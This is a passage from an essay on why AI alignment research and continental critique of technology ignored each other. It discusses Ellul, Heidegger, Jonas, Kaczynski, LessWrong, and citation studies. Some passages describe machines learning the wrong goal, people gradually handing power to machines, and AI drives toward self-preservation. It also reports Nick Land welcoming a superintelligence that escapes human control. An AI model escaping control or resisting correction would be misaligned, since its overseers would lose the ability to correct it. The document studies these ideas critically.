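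The two literatures share a fable. In a 1992 article, the Dreyfus brothers described an army project to train a neural network to spot tanks among trees. It did well until someone noticed that all the photographs with tanks came from a sunny day and the rest from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. The brothers used the story to show that networks don't generalise as people do. Yudkowsky told it in 2008, with the weather reversed, to show why this difference could be dangerous, since a machine could learn the wrong goal. He warned that the story might be apocryphal and did not cite the brothers.

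### Weizenbaum on what computers ought not to do

Joseph Weizenbaum asked whether there were tasks computers should not be given even if AI succeeded. He was Jewish, had left Berlin as a boy in 1936, and became a computer scientist at MIT. He later said he was the only member of the AI community who would be seen eating lunch with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In 1966, he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. It understood nothing, but his secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Some psychiatrists suggested that such programs could treat patients.

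In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to make a psychiatrist's or a judge's decisions, even if they could. He distinguished deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement that people acquire by living as human beings. He thought any intelligence a computer had would be alien to human concerns. He drew on Horkheimer for this argument, and titled one chapter "Against the Imperialism of Instrumental Reason".

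He gave two reasons not to pursue a project. Some projects replace a human relationship that depends on respect, understanding or love, as therapy does. Others have irreversible effects that nobody can fully foresee, and meet no pressing need. His example was speech recognition, which the American military was funding. He suspected that it would mainly help governments listen to telephone calls, and thought that only governments and very large companies would be able to afford it. The technology did make surveillance easier, but it also gives deaf people live captions on an ordinary phone, which suggests that a rule about unforeseeable effects is hard to apply in advance.

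Another chapter is about programs so large, and patched by so many people, that nobody understands them, although their users can't do without them. Weizenbaum said that the possibility Wiener had warned of in 1960 was already a reality. His book therefore combined Horkheimer's worry about ends with Wiener's worry about control, decades before anyone spoke of AI alignment.

The reception was hostile. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", called the book "moralistic and incoherent" and associated its outlook with Ellul and the American critics Lewis Mumford and Theodore Roszak. He objected that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites abuse by authorities. He had also suggested that judges know nothing that people could not tell a computer. At least one founder of AI had therefore heard of Ellul by 1976 and rejected his outlook. This is better evidence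 that the two traditions had incompatible premises than that separate institutions kept them apart. McCarthy's complaint about vagueness was partly fair, since Weizenbaum relied in part on his readers' disgust to identify which projects were obscene.

West Germany had an institute for questions like Weizenbaum's. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) describes how the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker predicted in 1968 that computers would transform people's lives and asked how anyone could remain free from "the control of anonymous powers". He also demanded a Hippocratic oath for scientists. He soon became the founding director of a Max Planck Institute for research on life in a scientific and technical world, and Habermas was co-director from 1971. Habermas's main work from those years was his theory of communicative action, which has little to do with computers.

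### From Ellul to Kaczynski, Kurzweil and Joy

An argument much like Ellul's did reach people who worried about AI through Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician who killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. The Washington Post printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, in September 1995, after he had offered to stop killing if a newspaper published it.

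The manifesto doesn't name Ellul. The political theorist Sean Fleming examined Kaczynski's papers for "The Unabomber and the Origins of Anti-Tech Radicalism" (2021) and concluded that Kaczynski had combined ideas from Ellul, the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. Kaczynski's debt to Ellul is clear in his claims that technology forms one system and that people can't keep its good parts and discard the bad. Unlike Ellul, who rejected violence, Kaczynski wanted a revolution to destroy that system.

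In one passage of the manifesto, Kaczynski imagined that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. He expected people to let the machines make more decisions because the results were better, until the decisions became too complex for people to make and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". He didn't expect the machines to seize power, or people to hand it over knowingly. If people did keep control, a small elite would have it and would no longer need anyone else.

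The first half follows Ellul's account of how calculation replaces choice. The second half is closer to the argument about gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues made thirty years later.

Kurzweil quoted the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) as "the new Luddite challenge" and named its author only on the next page. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read an early copy. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000), he says he was troubled to find some merit in Kaczynski's reasoning. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy thought he could easily have been the next target. He put the scenario to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This answer does little to rebut Kaczynski, who had predicted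 the same thing.

Joy's essay made the passage respectable enough for others to quote. *Man and Machine* (2013), a paper on risk and trust in AI, reproduces part of it in a footnote that credits Joy and Kaczynski but no earlier writer.

Nobody can measure how many readers the association with Kaczynski put off, and his notoriety may have drawn some attention to the argument. But anyone who quotes him has to begin by condemning him, as Joy did, and opponents can treat the belief that people can't steer technology as a symptom of extremism. Readers who met the argument through Kaczynski also missed most of Ellul's thinking. *The Technological Society* explains why people come to value efficiency, and critics had been objecting to its account for forty years. The passage in Kurzweil and Joy presents a frightening scenario, but it assumes that better results appeal to people without explaining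 why.

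## Institutions, language and style as barriers

By the 1960s, most philosophy departments in Britain and the United States taught little recent French or German philosophy, so someone who met Ellul's argument only through Kaczynski would probably not have found the original there. The split between analytic and continental philosophy is older than AI research, and one of its best-known episodes is Rudolf Carnap's attack on Heidegger in 1931.

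### Carnap's attack on Heidegger

In his 1929 lecture "What Is Metaphysics?", Heidegger observed that scientists study what exists and nothing else. He then asked about this "nothing" and answered that "the nothing itself nothings". Carnap, who belonged to a group of scientifically minded philosophers in Vienna, used the sentence as his main example of nonsense in an essay on eliminating metaphysics.

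Carnap pointed out that "Rain is outside" and "Nothing is outside" look alike, although only the first names something. In the new logic, the second sentence becomes:

¬∃*x* Outside(*x*)

This means that there is no *x* such that *x* is outside. The word "nothing" is gone, so nobody can ask what the nothing is like or what it does. Carnap considered whether Heidegger had used the word in a special sense, perhaps to name a mood, but rejected this because Heidegger had introduced it in the ordinary phrase "nothing else". He concluded that metaphysicians express an attitude to life, as musicians do, but lack the musicians' talent for it.

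Heidegger had expected the objection. He said in the lecture that his question broke the rules of logic, but denied that logic had the final word. In a draft for his 1935 lectures, he linked Carnap's kind of philosophy with Russian communism and noted its success in America.

Carnap's argument doesn't work against critics of technology in general. He held that a meaningful statement must be true or false by logic alone or open to checking by experience. Ellul's claims about factories and Horkheimer's about markets are partly empirical, so they could pass this test. Analytic philosophers also gave up the test long before Bostrom wrote about extinction, and many went back to metaphysics. If Carnap's essay still influenced readers in 2000, it did so through the habits it encouraged.

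Horkheimer took the opposite side in 1937. He accused Carnap's circle of accepting the facts as given and so being unable to criticise the society that produced them. Otto Neurath, a socialist member of the circle, wrote a reply for Horkheimer's journal, but Horkheimer refused to print it. Both men were refugees from fascism and had recently discussed working together, but the disagreement ended their contact.

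### Departments and jobs

The most familiar number for the divide comes from the PhilPapers surveys of professional philosophers, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and 2020. About 80% of respondents called themselves analytic. But in 2020 the organisers sent about four-fifths of their 7,685 invitations to philosophers in six English-speaking countries, and elsewhere they invited only people who had published in English. Only 23% of those invited completed the survey. The 80% is therefore fair evidence about who holds jobs in English-speaking departments but very poor evidence about philosophers worldwide.

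The organisers' trouble with the questions may be more informative. They wanted every question to be familiar to at least half the philosophers they invited, and they struggled to find any from non-analytic traditions that met this standard. In PhilPeople's *Editors' thoughts*, they accept that it is reasonable to complain that the questions favoured certain traditions, and report that respondents from other traditions often felt "somewhat alienated". The Point's *Where the Light Is Better*, an essay about the survey, opens with the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there.

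American philosophers who worked on Heidegger or Husserl had their own organisation from 1962, the Society for Phenomenology and Existential Philosophy. Others taught in departments of literature or political theory. A student of logic or decision theory, the subjects closest to Bostrom's work, could easily finish a doctorate without meeting any of them. Given this separation, it is unsurprising that such students didn't know Ellul or Jonas, but it can't explain why people who left university departments, or never entered them, didn't read more widely.

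### Oxford, the Bay Area and their funders

Many alignment writers had no ordinary academic job. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 as part of Oxford's philosophy faculty, near analytic philosophers such as Parfit. Yudkowsky, who did not attend university, worked in California at the institute he had helped found. In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The next year, Open Philanthropy, which distributes much of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, granted about $5.5 million for a new centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell.

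A young researcher could therefore build a career on the approval of a few donors and colleagues who had read mostly the same books. Applicants would have had little reason to mention Heidegger, even if nobody forbade it, since a grant reader worried about extinction from AI would have wanted to know how the project might prevent it.

Nobody has shown that funders rejected work that drew on continental philosophy, so this is evidence of a separate career path, not of exclusion. Alignment writers were outside continental philosophy, but they were also on the edge of analytic philosophy. According to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the philosophy faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring from 2020, and it closed in April 2024.

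### Forums in place of journals

Yudkowsky published much of his early work as blog posts, and from 2009 the main place for such posts was LessWrong, a website where members comment and vote on one another's essays. Authors there can publish within minutes and receive detailed criticism the same day. A journal editor might have sent an essay on runaway technology to a referee who knew Winner's books, but commenters on LessWrong usually recommended earlier posts.

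The forum's members also neglected analytic philosophers. In *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language*, Reason (2021) describes offering bounties in 2020 to anyone who could find clear precedents in mainstream philosophy for ideas that Yudkowsky or the blogger Scott Alexander had presented as their own. Critics had said that LessWrong "badly reinvented" much of analytic philosophy. If members overlooked philosophers who wrote in their own language and style, their neglect of French and German writers need not reflect any special dislike.

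LessWrong published an interview in July 2020 with Jonathan Livengood, a philosopher of science who had read the site as a graduate student in Pittsburgh. He remembered its discussions as somewhere between very good amateur philosophy and the lower end of professional work. He didn't think its ideas were far from the mainstream, and he placed the site with a group of departments, including Carnegie Mellon's, whose members like mathematics and scientific evidence and want steady progress on narrow problems. He thought Carnap would be in that camp if he were alive today.

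The forum post *2020 PhilPapers Survey results* fits Livengood's description. Its author, a self-described opinionated LessWrong contributor, asks why the site's decision theorists disagree so much with academic ones. Members who followed academic philosophy this way were still unlikely to come across Jonas's work. However, Livengood is only one reader, and he was describing the site's early years.

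### One claim in two idioms

Suppose a newspaper editor starts choosing stories by how many clicks they receive. Someone in the continental tradition might describe what follows like this:

The editor thinks he is consulting the numbers, but relying on them has already shaped his idea of what a reader is. He sees her only as attention to be gathered. He no longer notices what can't be counted, and he is unaware that he is missing it.

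An analytic philosopher might make the same claim with a model. Each story has some value to the person who reads it and some "bait", which attracts clicks without being worth anything to her:

clicks = value + bait

An investigation with a value of 8 and bait of 1 gets 9 clicks. A quiz with a value of 1 and bait of 10 gets 11. An editor who publishes whatever gets the most clicks prints the quiz, although the investigation is worth eight times as much to readers. Choosing by clicks works well while all the stories have about the same amount of bait, but it fails once writers learn to add more.

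An analytic reader will ask what the first version claims. Numbers can't literally teach anyone, so she'll ask who changed the editor's mind, and when. She'll also ask what would count against the claim, because if the editor said he still heard the silence, the writer could answer that he was deceiving himself.

A continental reader of the second version will ask where the 8 came from, because the model assumes that a story has a fixed value to readers before anyone measures clicks. But people who read quizzes every day may come to want quizzes, and an editor may forget that he ever wanted anything else for them. The model also starts with an editor who already thinks of his readers as a total, which is what the first writer found strange.

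Either side could answer some of these complaints. The modeller could let each story's value depend on what people read last year, which would capture much of what the first passage says about the editor and his readers. The first writer could name a newspaper and compare what its editors said at meetings before and after they installed the click counter. But the model alone can't determine whether the loss should be measured by readers' old tastes or their new ones. The first writer implies an answer through a sad tone but gives no reason for it.

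### How much style puts readers off

In 1992, nineteen philosophers, including W. V. O. Quine, wrote to *The Times* to oppose Cambridge's plan to give the French philosopher Jacques Derrida an honorary degree. They said his work didn't meet accepted standards of clarity and rigour. Cambridge's academics approved the degree by 336 votes to 204. Four years later, the physicist Alan Sokal published a deliberately nonsensical article, full of French theory, in an American cultural studies journal. Many scientists and programmers who had never read Derrida heard about the hoax.

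Both quarrels were mainly about French writers of a later generation than Ellul and Jonas. Ellul wrote as a sociologist, and Jonas explained his premises more patiently than many analytic philosophers do. If readers avoided Ellul and Jonas because of Derrida's style, they were judging the two by the label "continental" rather than by their own writing.

In 2026, IanWS, who had studied French philosophy at college before taking up alignment research, published a LessWrong post called "Agent Foundations Reminds Me of Continental Philosophy". Agent foundations is the branch of alignment research that looks for a mathematical theory of what agents are and how they reason. He said it reminded him of the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who wrote parts of his theory as algebra. One of his examples is Andrew Critch's series of posts about boundaries. Critch starts with an employee who keeps work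 out of her private life, and later defines a boundary with a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. IanWS liked the idea but feared that the mathematics made it look more precise than it was.

Commenters objected that IanWS was accusing the field of being both too loose and too formal. One wrote that analytic philosophy would be the better comparison if the field's mathematics had lost touch with reality. Another defended the abstraction, arguing that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. IanWS replied that he mainly meant the habit of leaving assumptions unstated, and he agreed that his examples could have been better.

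The exchange is only one discussion, but everyone in it understood "continental" as a criticism. It also shows that the two styles don't match the two traditions very closely, since alignment writers have relied on parables about genies and paperclips from the beginning. IanWS does know some of the French literature. He credits Foucault with using history to reveal how power works and criticises Lacan and Derrida for obscurity, but he doesn't discuss the critics of technology.

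### Translation in both directions

English readers had the main books by Ellul, Heidegger, Horkheimer and Jonas by 1984, but other books took much longer to reach them. Gilbert Simondon's 1958 book on technical objects, which Hui relies on, had no complete published English translation until 2017. Günther Anders, a student of Heidegger, is a more important case. He wrote about human extinction as early as 1956, in a book whose title means "the obsolescence of the human being". He argued that people can now make far more than they can imagine, so they build bombs whose effects they can't picture or feel. The book had no full English translation for nearly seventy years.

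Anders's argument is close to what Bostrom later wrote about the neglect of existential risk. An English edition in the 1960s might have made Anders a continental influence on AI alignment, but alignment writers also didn't take up the short essays on the bomb that he published in American magazines.

There was almost no delay in the other direction. Suhrkamp, which also publishes Adorno and Habermas, published the German translation of *Superintelligence* in 2014, the same year as the original. German philosophers could therefore read Bostrom at once, from a publisher they respected, and most of them could have read him in English anyway. A lack of translation therefore doesn't explain why they didn't reply at length.

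### Heidegger's politics

Heidegger became rector of Freiburg University in April 1933, joined the Nazi party in May, and told students in November that Hitler alone was Germany's present and future reality and its law. He resigned as rector after a year but stayed in the party until 1945, and the authorities then barred him from teaching until 1951. When he published his 1935 lectures in 1953, he kept a phrase about the "inner truth and greatness" of the Nazi movement, followed by a note in brackets that this greatness lay in the encounter between modern humanity and planetary technology. In 2014, Heidegger's editor began publishing the private notebooks in which Heidegger had connected Jews with the calculating way of thinking he blamed for the modern world.

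Heidegger associated calculation with Jews, which gives readers a serious reason to distrust his critique of technology. They will want to check whether his concept of enframing depends on that association. It doesn't seem to, since a person can describe how a power company sees a river without any theory about who is to blame. But an engineer with many other books to read may reasonably decide not to check.

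Heidegger's politics can explain only a small part of the neglect. Horkheimer and Jonas were Jews whom the Nazis drove into exile, and Ellul helped the French Resistance, but alignment writers neglected them too. Analytic philosophers still use the logic of Gottlob Frege, whose 1924 diary contains antisemitic remarks, although Frege's opinions are easier to separate from his proofs than Heidegger's are from his history of the West. Some people in technology know continental philosophy mainly through Nick Land, a British writer whose far-right politics may have added to the distrust.

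### Where German concern about technology went

In Germany, many people who worried about technology in the 1970s and 1980s went on to advise parliament. They borrowed technology assessment, the systematic study of a technology's likely effects before it spreads, from the United States, where Congress had set up an office for it in 1972. The German parliament opened its own office in 1990, and researchers in Karlsruhe still run it. Congress closed the American office in 1995.

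In 1991, the Association of German Engineers published a guideline, written partly by philosophers, that names eight values for judging a technology. They include efficiency in use and economy, but also health, environmental quality and the development of people's personalities. An engineer who follows the guideline has to consider goals that Ellul thought technicians would ignore, though it can't make her employer give up a profitable product.

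Ethics councils turned other worries into rules. In 2017, a German government commission on self-driving cars, led by a former judge of the Constitutional Court, said that a car in an unavoidable accident must not choose its victims by age or sex. It also rejected trading one victim against another, though it allowed general programming that reduces the number of injuries. After the protests against Peter Singer, German experts had good reason to be careful with any question about whose life counts.

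Legislators had started even earlier, when the German state of Hesse passed the world's first general data protection law in 1970. A French law of 1978 opens with the principle that computing must serve every citizen, and it barred judges from basing a decision about someone's conduct on an automated profile alone. The European Union's data protection rules now similarly protect people from many other automated decisions. In 1994, Germany added to its constitution a duty to protect the natural foundations of life, out of responsibility towards future generations. Jonas would have approved of the wording, and his popularity probably helped the clause pass, though environmental groups had campaigned for one for years.

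A philosopher in Germany could therefore spend a career on the dangers of technology without writing anything an alignment researcher would come across. Parliament wanted reports in German on genetically modified crops or data storage, and a committee deciding what next year's law should say has little use for a theory of superintelligence. This work is good evidence that German concern didn't disappear, and it makes separate institutions a more convincing explanation for Germany. Separate institutions explain less about France, where Ellul had no comparable institution supporting him.

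European law has since brought the two kinds of work together. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates particular uses of AI with the kind of rules that technology assessors recommend, such as human oversight of systems that screen job applicants. It also covers the most capable general-purpose models, and one of its introductory paragraphs mentions problems of control relating to "alignment with human intent".

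### Two studies of a neighbouring divide

Researchers have measured the gap between AI safety and AI ethics, which is different from the gap between AI alignment and continental critique of technology. A map of co-authorship at computer science conferences can't show whether researchers read continental critics such as Ellul. AI ethics is also only loosely connected to these critics. Roytburg and Miller, for example, cite an article about Foucault when they say that AI ethics draws on critical theory.

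They picked out papers with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and then had a language model check the results. Their finding that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one field comes with separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%). It may seem odd that the total is higher than both. The three figures fit together if 1,000 pairs of co-authors divide like this:

| Pair | Number |
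|---|---|
| Both in safety | 469 |
| Both in ethics | 362 |
| One in each | 169 |

The 169 mixed pairs lower the within-field share for both safety (469 out of 638) and ethics (362 out of 531), but they count only once in the total (831 out of 1,000). If the same authors had paired up at random, about half the pairs would still have been within one field, so 83.1% is high but not close to complete separation. These figures include no third group, so Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left out the 51% of authors whose work matched both sets of keywords or to have assigned each of them to one field.

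Roytburg and Miller's claim that about 5% of papers account for most links between AI safety and AI ethics is weaker than it looks, partly because their detailed results are about authors rather than papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore exists because a few people in AI have very many co-authors. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers can reach one another through five or fewer collaborations, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

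Roytburg and Miller also give two explanations that are hard to reconcile, and their data can't distinguish between them. Early in the paper, they suggest that disagreements over risk, evidence and moral priorities underlie the separation. In the conclusion, they say that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual.

A second study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), compared the topics of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took the ethics papers from two conferences. Safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took the safety papers from an earlier review and from the websites of laboratories, institutes and individual researchers. One of the two then read every title and abstract, in random order, and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk and of remedy.

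The ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination, and the safety papers with badly specified systems. But the two groups overlapped in seven areas, including misuse, weak governance and unreliable benchmarks. Researchers in both fields also worried that people can't understand how AI systems reach decisions. Ethics researchers often wanted explanations people could use to challenge a decision, such as a refused loan, while safety researchers more often wanted to monitor and control the system.

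Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that abstracts in the two fields have become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. They warn that part of this may come from researchers using AI tools that make everyone's prose sound the same. A more important limit for alignment is that they left out blog posts, which usually lack the information they needed, so their study misses most of what alignment writers publish on forums such as LessWrong.

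The two studies provide a useful comparison because researchers in safety and ethics separated within a few years, even though they mostly write in English, study the same machines and often work in the same departments. A split of this kind therefore does not require differences in language or nationality.

### A small count of citations

No published study appears to count citations between alignment writers and the continental critics of technology. This report's own informal count covers only four central alignment texts: Bostrom's "Existential Risks" (2002), Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). None of them cites Ellul, Heidegger, Horkheimer or Jonas.

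The four critics all died before 2002, so they couldn't have cited Bostrom. The fairest way to check whether their tradition engages with his work is to look at later scholars who apply the critics' ideas to existential risk. Hecker on Heidegger, Højme on Horkheimer and Adorno, and Heystee on Ellul all discuss Bostrom directly.

The count of none out of four against three out of three exaggerates the difference. Hecker, Højme and Heystee were writing about existential risk, so they could hardly have left out Bostrom, but most books about Heidegger never mention Bostrom. Two of the alignment texts are technical papers that would have had little reason to cite Kant either. Replacing one of the four with Bostrom's 2005 paper on posthuman dignity would add a citation of Jonas. But the omission of Jonas from "Existential Risks" is harder to excuse, because the paper is a philosopher's survey of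 how humanity might end, and Jonas had written a book on the duty to prevent that.

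## Published attempts to connect the two

Hecker, Højme and Heystee are among the few writers who have tried to connect the two traditions. Some work in this small literature relates a single continental thinker to the fear of superintelligence, as Thomson does with Heidegger and the 2024 conference paper does with Jonas. Other writers have tried to connect the traditions more broadly, and a few have built on the connection.

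### Hecker's political theory of existential risk

Hecker asks why existential risk researchers think almost no one else shares their concerns. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2017 that only "a small community of serious thinkers" had seriously addressed such risks. Hecker answers that this is true only of work aimed at reducing particular dangers. Philosophers had been asking for much longer how technology affects human agency and values. He focuses on Heidegger and two of his students, Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders.

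He finds that Heidegger alone leaves people unable to do anything about extinction, because on Heidegger's account every action they take within the technological way of seeing strengthens it. Arendt and Anders kept much of Heidegger's critique but worried about the survival of the species and wanted people to act politically. Anders thought the atomic bomb had begun humanity's last age, however long it lasted, because people would keep the ability to destroy themselves until they used it.

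Hecker's main charge is that existential risk researchers turn the future into a problem of technical optimisation. Bostrom conjectured that unless research stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some technology could provide. If superintelligence is one of these capabilities, humanity's future depends on whether programmers give the first superintelligent machine the right goals. Hecker considers this approach self-defeating because researchers who regard the human species as one more process that technology can redesign have no fixed idea of what they want to save. Some of them even hope that, in the best futures, nobody will still be human.

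He anticipates the reply that, for now, everyone knows well enough what humanity is. He answers that the problem can't wait until engineers can design new people, because technology already undermines people's sense of what matters. The reply is stronger than he allows, since an engineered virus that killed everyone would end humanity under any definition. His criticism applies better to what Bostrom calls crunches, in which humanity survives and someone still has to say what it has lost.

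In his chapter on AI, Hecker complains that people who warn of superintelligence switch between two meanings of "intelligence". Müller and Cannon made the same complaint three years later. Hecker also discusses Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, who argued in 2012 that belief in the singularity resembles religious faith. They claimed that a sharp toddler was far better at conversation than any machine, a claim that language models have since made untenable. Hecker doesn't think "faith" is the right word. He traces belief in the singularity to the assumption that people can understand and rebuild whatever exists in nature, including the brain.

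Hecker's most original claim is that alignment researchers have rediscovered Heidegger's fear without knowing it. Anders imagined the atomic bomb saying that it's all the same whether the world exists or not. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI "neither hates you, nor loves you", but can use your atoms for something else. Hecker sees the paperclip maximiser as a machine that treats everything as standing reserve. He concludes that engineers must solve a problem of "ontology-alignment" before they can align values. A self-driving car, for example, has to recognise a child in a mass of pixels before it can apply a rule about children.

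Despite the resemblance, Heidegger feared that people would come to see the world this way, while Yudkowsky feared what a machine would do to people. Engineers have also made more progress on ontology than Hecker could have expected in 2018, since language models learn human categories from human writing. But a model that has learned the category "child" well may still pursue a goal that harms children. No existential risk researcher appears to have published a reply to the dissertation.

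### *Calamity Theory* and the word "existential"

Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods published a short critique of existential risk, *Calamity Theory*, in 2021. In the chapter *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, they write that they have never seen anyone in the field discuss what "existential" means. Bostrom uses the word for threats to humanity as a whole, while existentialist philosophers used it for the situation of a particular person who knows she will die and has to make sense of her life with no guarantee that it has meaning.

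Some of those philosophers also thought about extinction. Kierkegaard, in *Fear and Trembling* (1843), pictured human generations following one another like leaves in a forest and asked how anyone could bear life if oblivion awaited them all. Thirty years later, Nietzsche told a fable about clever animals who invented knowledge on a star that soon went cold. Kierkegaard turned to faith, and Nietzsche thought people should affirm their lives anyway, but neither tried to prevent the end he described.

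Schuster and Woods observe that Bostrom shares the existentialists' preoccupation with death but hopes to overcome it by becoming posthuman. They would instead begin with care, which Heidegger considered part of what a human being is. They correct Heidegger with the help of Simone de Beauvoir, who wrote about living as a woman, and Frantz Fanon, who wrote about living as a Black person under colonial rule. Schuster and Woods want people to confront existing harms such as racism and economic oppression, and to invent new forms of democracy, perhaps including a planetary government. They admit that existential thought alone won't stop a catastrophe, but argue that care and cooperation have helped people survive recent ones, such as COVID-19.

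*Calamity Theory* objects to the word "existential", but the objection is weak because Bostrom defined his term and could use another without changing his argument. The book's alternative, which relies on people caring for one another, also works better for some disasters than for others. Nurses and neighbours could look after people during the pandemic because most of the population was still alive. Existential risk researchers are most worried about disasters that leave nobody to care for anyone. These researchers don't appear to have answered the book.

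### Phenomenology and Foucault as tools for alignment

Gordon Worley was already part of the alignment community when he came to continental philosophy. He described his philosophical ancestry as closer to Kierkegaard, Hegel, Husserl and Sartre than to Hume and Russell, which is unusual on LessWrong. "Formally Stating the AI Alignment Problem" (2018) starts from a common version of the problem, in which a machine should maximise the same utility function as people do. But people's preferences are often inconsistent, and no utility function can represent them when they are. Worley therefore dropped one assumption after another until he reached Husserl's description of experience, in which someone is always conscious of something. On this account, to value a thing is to experience it in a certain way, so he concluded that only a conscious machine could be aligned. Hecker, who had found a problem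 for alignment in Heidegger, quoted this conclusion as a sign that alignment researchers were beginning to notice it too.

Worley's condition excludes fewer machines than it seems to, because he also accepts a form of panpsychism, the view that mind is widespread in nature. If even simple devices have some experience, the condition won't help engineers decide which machines they can align. Engineers would still need to control a dangerous machine that had no experience.

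His 2020 article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* is more practical. Alignment researchers have to rely on philosophical assumptions they can't check, and Worley advises them to choose the ones that would do the least harm if false. Suppose a team assumes that moral truths exist and that any superintelligence will discover and obey them. If the team is wrong, the result could be catastrophic. A team that assumes the opposite may do unnecessary work, but its machine will be no less safe. This is close to Jonas's rule of giving the bad prognosis more weight, though Worley derived it by comparing the harm from different kinds of error.

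A LessWrong member thought phenomenology might help people decide which machines deserve moral concern, but doubted that it could show how AI would work. This fairly describes its limits so far, since Worley offered engineers a way to choose assumptions but no method for training a model.

A paper in *AI & Society* uses Michel Foucault's work to recast alignment as a mutual process that involves changes in both people and machines. Foucault studied how prisons, schools and barracks shape people by constantly watching and correcting them, and later how people shape themselves. Developers shape a model in a similar way to those institutions when they reward some of its answers and penalise others. The paper argues that ChatGPT can't shape itself because it can't reflect on itself or direct its own development. It proposes four requirements for a machine that could shape itself: embodied self-care,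 an embodied relation to the world, imagination and reflexivity.

These are odd things to ask for if the worry is AI takeover, because Omohundro's chess robot also acts to preserve itself. A machine that can change its own conduct may change it in ways people don't want, so supporters of mutual alignment need to say when people may overrule the machine. The paper's author announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum and warned readers that the approach might seem a bit alien. The post appears to have received no comments.

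### Negarestani's rational machine

Two other philosophers with continental backgrounds welcome machine intelligence, but for opposite reasons. The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani argued in *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018) that a mind can exist only among others who hold it to account, an idea he took from Hegel. An intelligent being, in his sense, makes claims, answers objections, and revises its beliefs and goals when the objections are good. He imagined a machine that learns to do this as a child does, by growing up among speakers.

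He restated his position in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a polemic in the online magazine Triple Ampersand. He treats being human as a status that anything capable of judgement could acquire, whatever its body is made of. People would have to recognise a machine with that status as an agent and could not keep it as a slave. He refuses to call a machine superintelligent if people can only obey it, because they could not question or correct it.

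By this standard, a paperclip maximiser isn't intelligent, but people would have just as much reason to fear it. A note on Triple Ampersand, apparently by Negarestani, now makes a similar point. It still treats the book's account as a test of rational agency but no longer as a forecast, because today's systems can become better at acting without becoming better at reasoning about what they do. Bostrom meant nearly the same thing when he said that his thesis was about intelligence, not rationality. Negarestani reached the distinction through Hegel, and he seems to have recognised its importance only after seeing how AI actually developed.

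### Land's argument against orthogonality

Nick Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Williams (2013), in *Escape Velocities*, calls him the key figure in the revival of accelerationism. Accelerationism began with French books of the 1970s by Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, Jean-François Lyotard and Jean Baudrillard. Marx had written that capital is the real barrier to capitalist production. According to the critic Benjamin Noys, who coined the term "accelerationism", accelerationists wanted to crash through that barrier by turning capitalism against itself.

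Land takes up the orthogonality thesis, starting from Omohundro's list of means that almost any agent would want. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, finds this first step irrefutable, since anyone who wants to read *Hamlet* must learn to read. Land then makes the much bolder claim that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes". He thinks nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating useful ones. He also expects a machine whose only goal is to improve its own intelligence to outcompete any machine with another goal.

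Human evolution supports the first half of this better than the second. A taste for sugar probably helped our ancestors get enough energy, but people now enjoy sweets for their own sake, even when sweets make them ill. If a means to survival can become an end that no longer serves it, capable minds can have purposes beyond Omohundro's list, as the orthogonality thesis allows.

Land also rewrites one of Yudkowsky's examples. Yudkowsky had argued that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he could predict what he would do after taking it. In Land's version, the pill makes Gandhi far more intelligent but may change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land thinks refusing this pill means distrusting thought itself. But Gandhi could trust the pill to make him more intelligent and still care what he would use his intelligence for. Land would object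 that this assumes intelligence and goals are separate, which he denies, so neither side can use the example to settle that question.

He agrees with Bostrom that a superintelligence could escape human control and disregard human interests, but he welcomes the prospect.

Negarestani objects that outcompeting its rivals proves only that a machine can win. Land also argues that if everything we want depends on first building a superintelligence, then a superintelligence is what we really want. Negarestani replies that he needs oxygen to write, but it doesn't follow that he really wants oxygen and not writing. Both objections are sound, and they defeat Land's reasons for celebrating. Land's forecast survives them, because a machine could win without deserving to. The forecast is weaker where there is no serious competition, as Dafoe's mechanism suggests. Members of LessWrong similarly argued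 that a world government could in principle stop the selection Land describes.

### The replies on LessWrong

The blogger Scott Alexander discussed Land as early as 2014, in "Meditations on Moloch". He agreed with Land that unrestrained competition destroys whatever people value besides winning, but drew the opposite conclusion, that people should build a superintelligence that shares their values and can end the competition.

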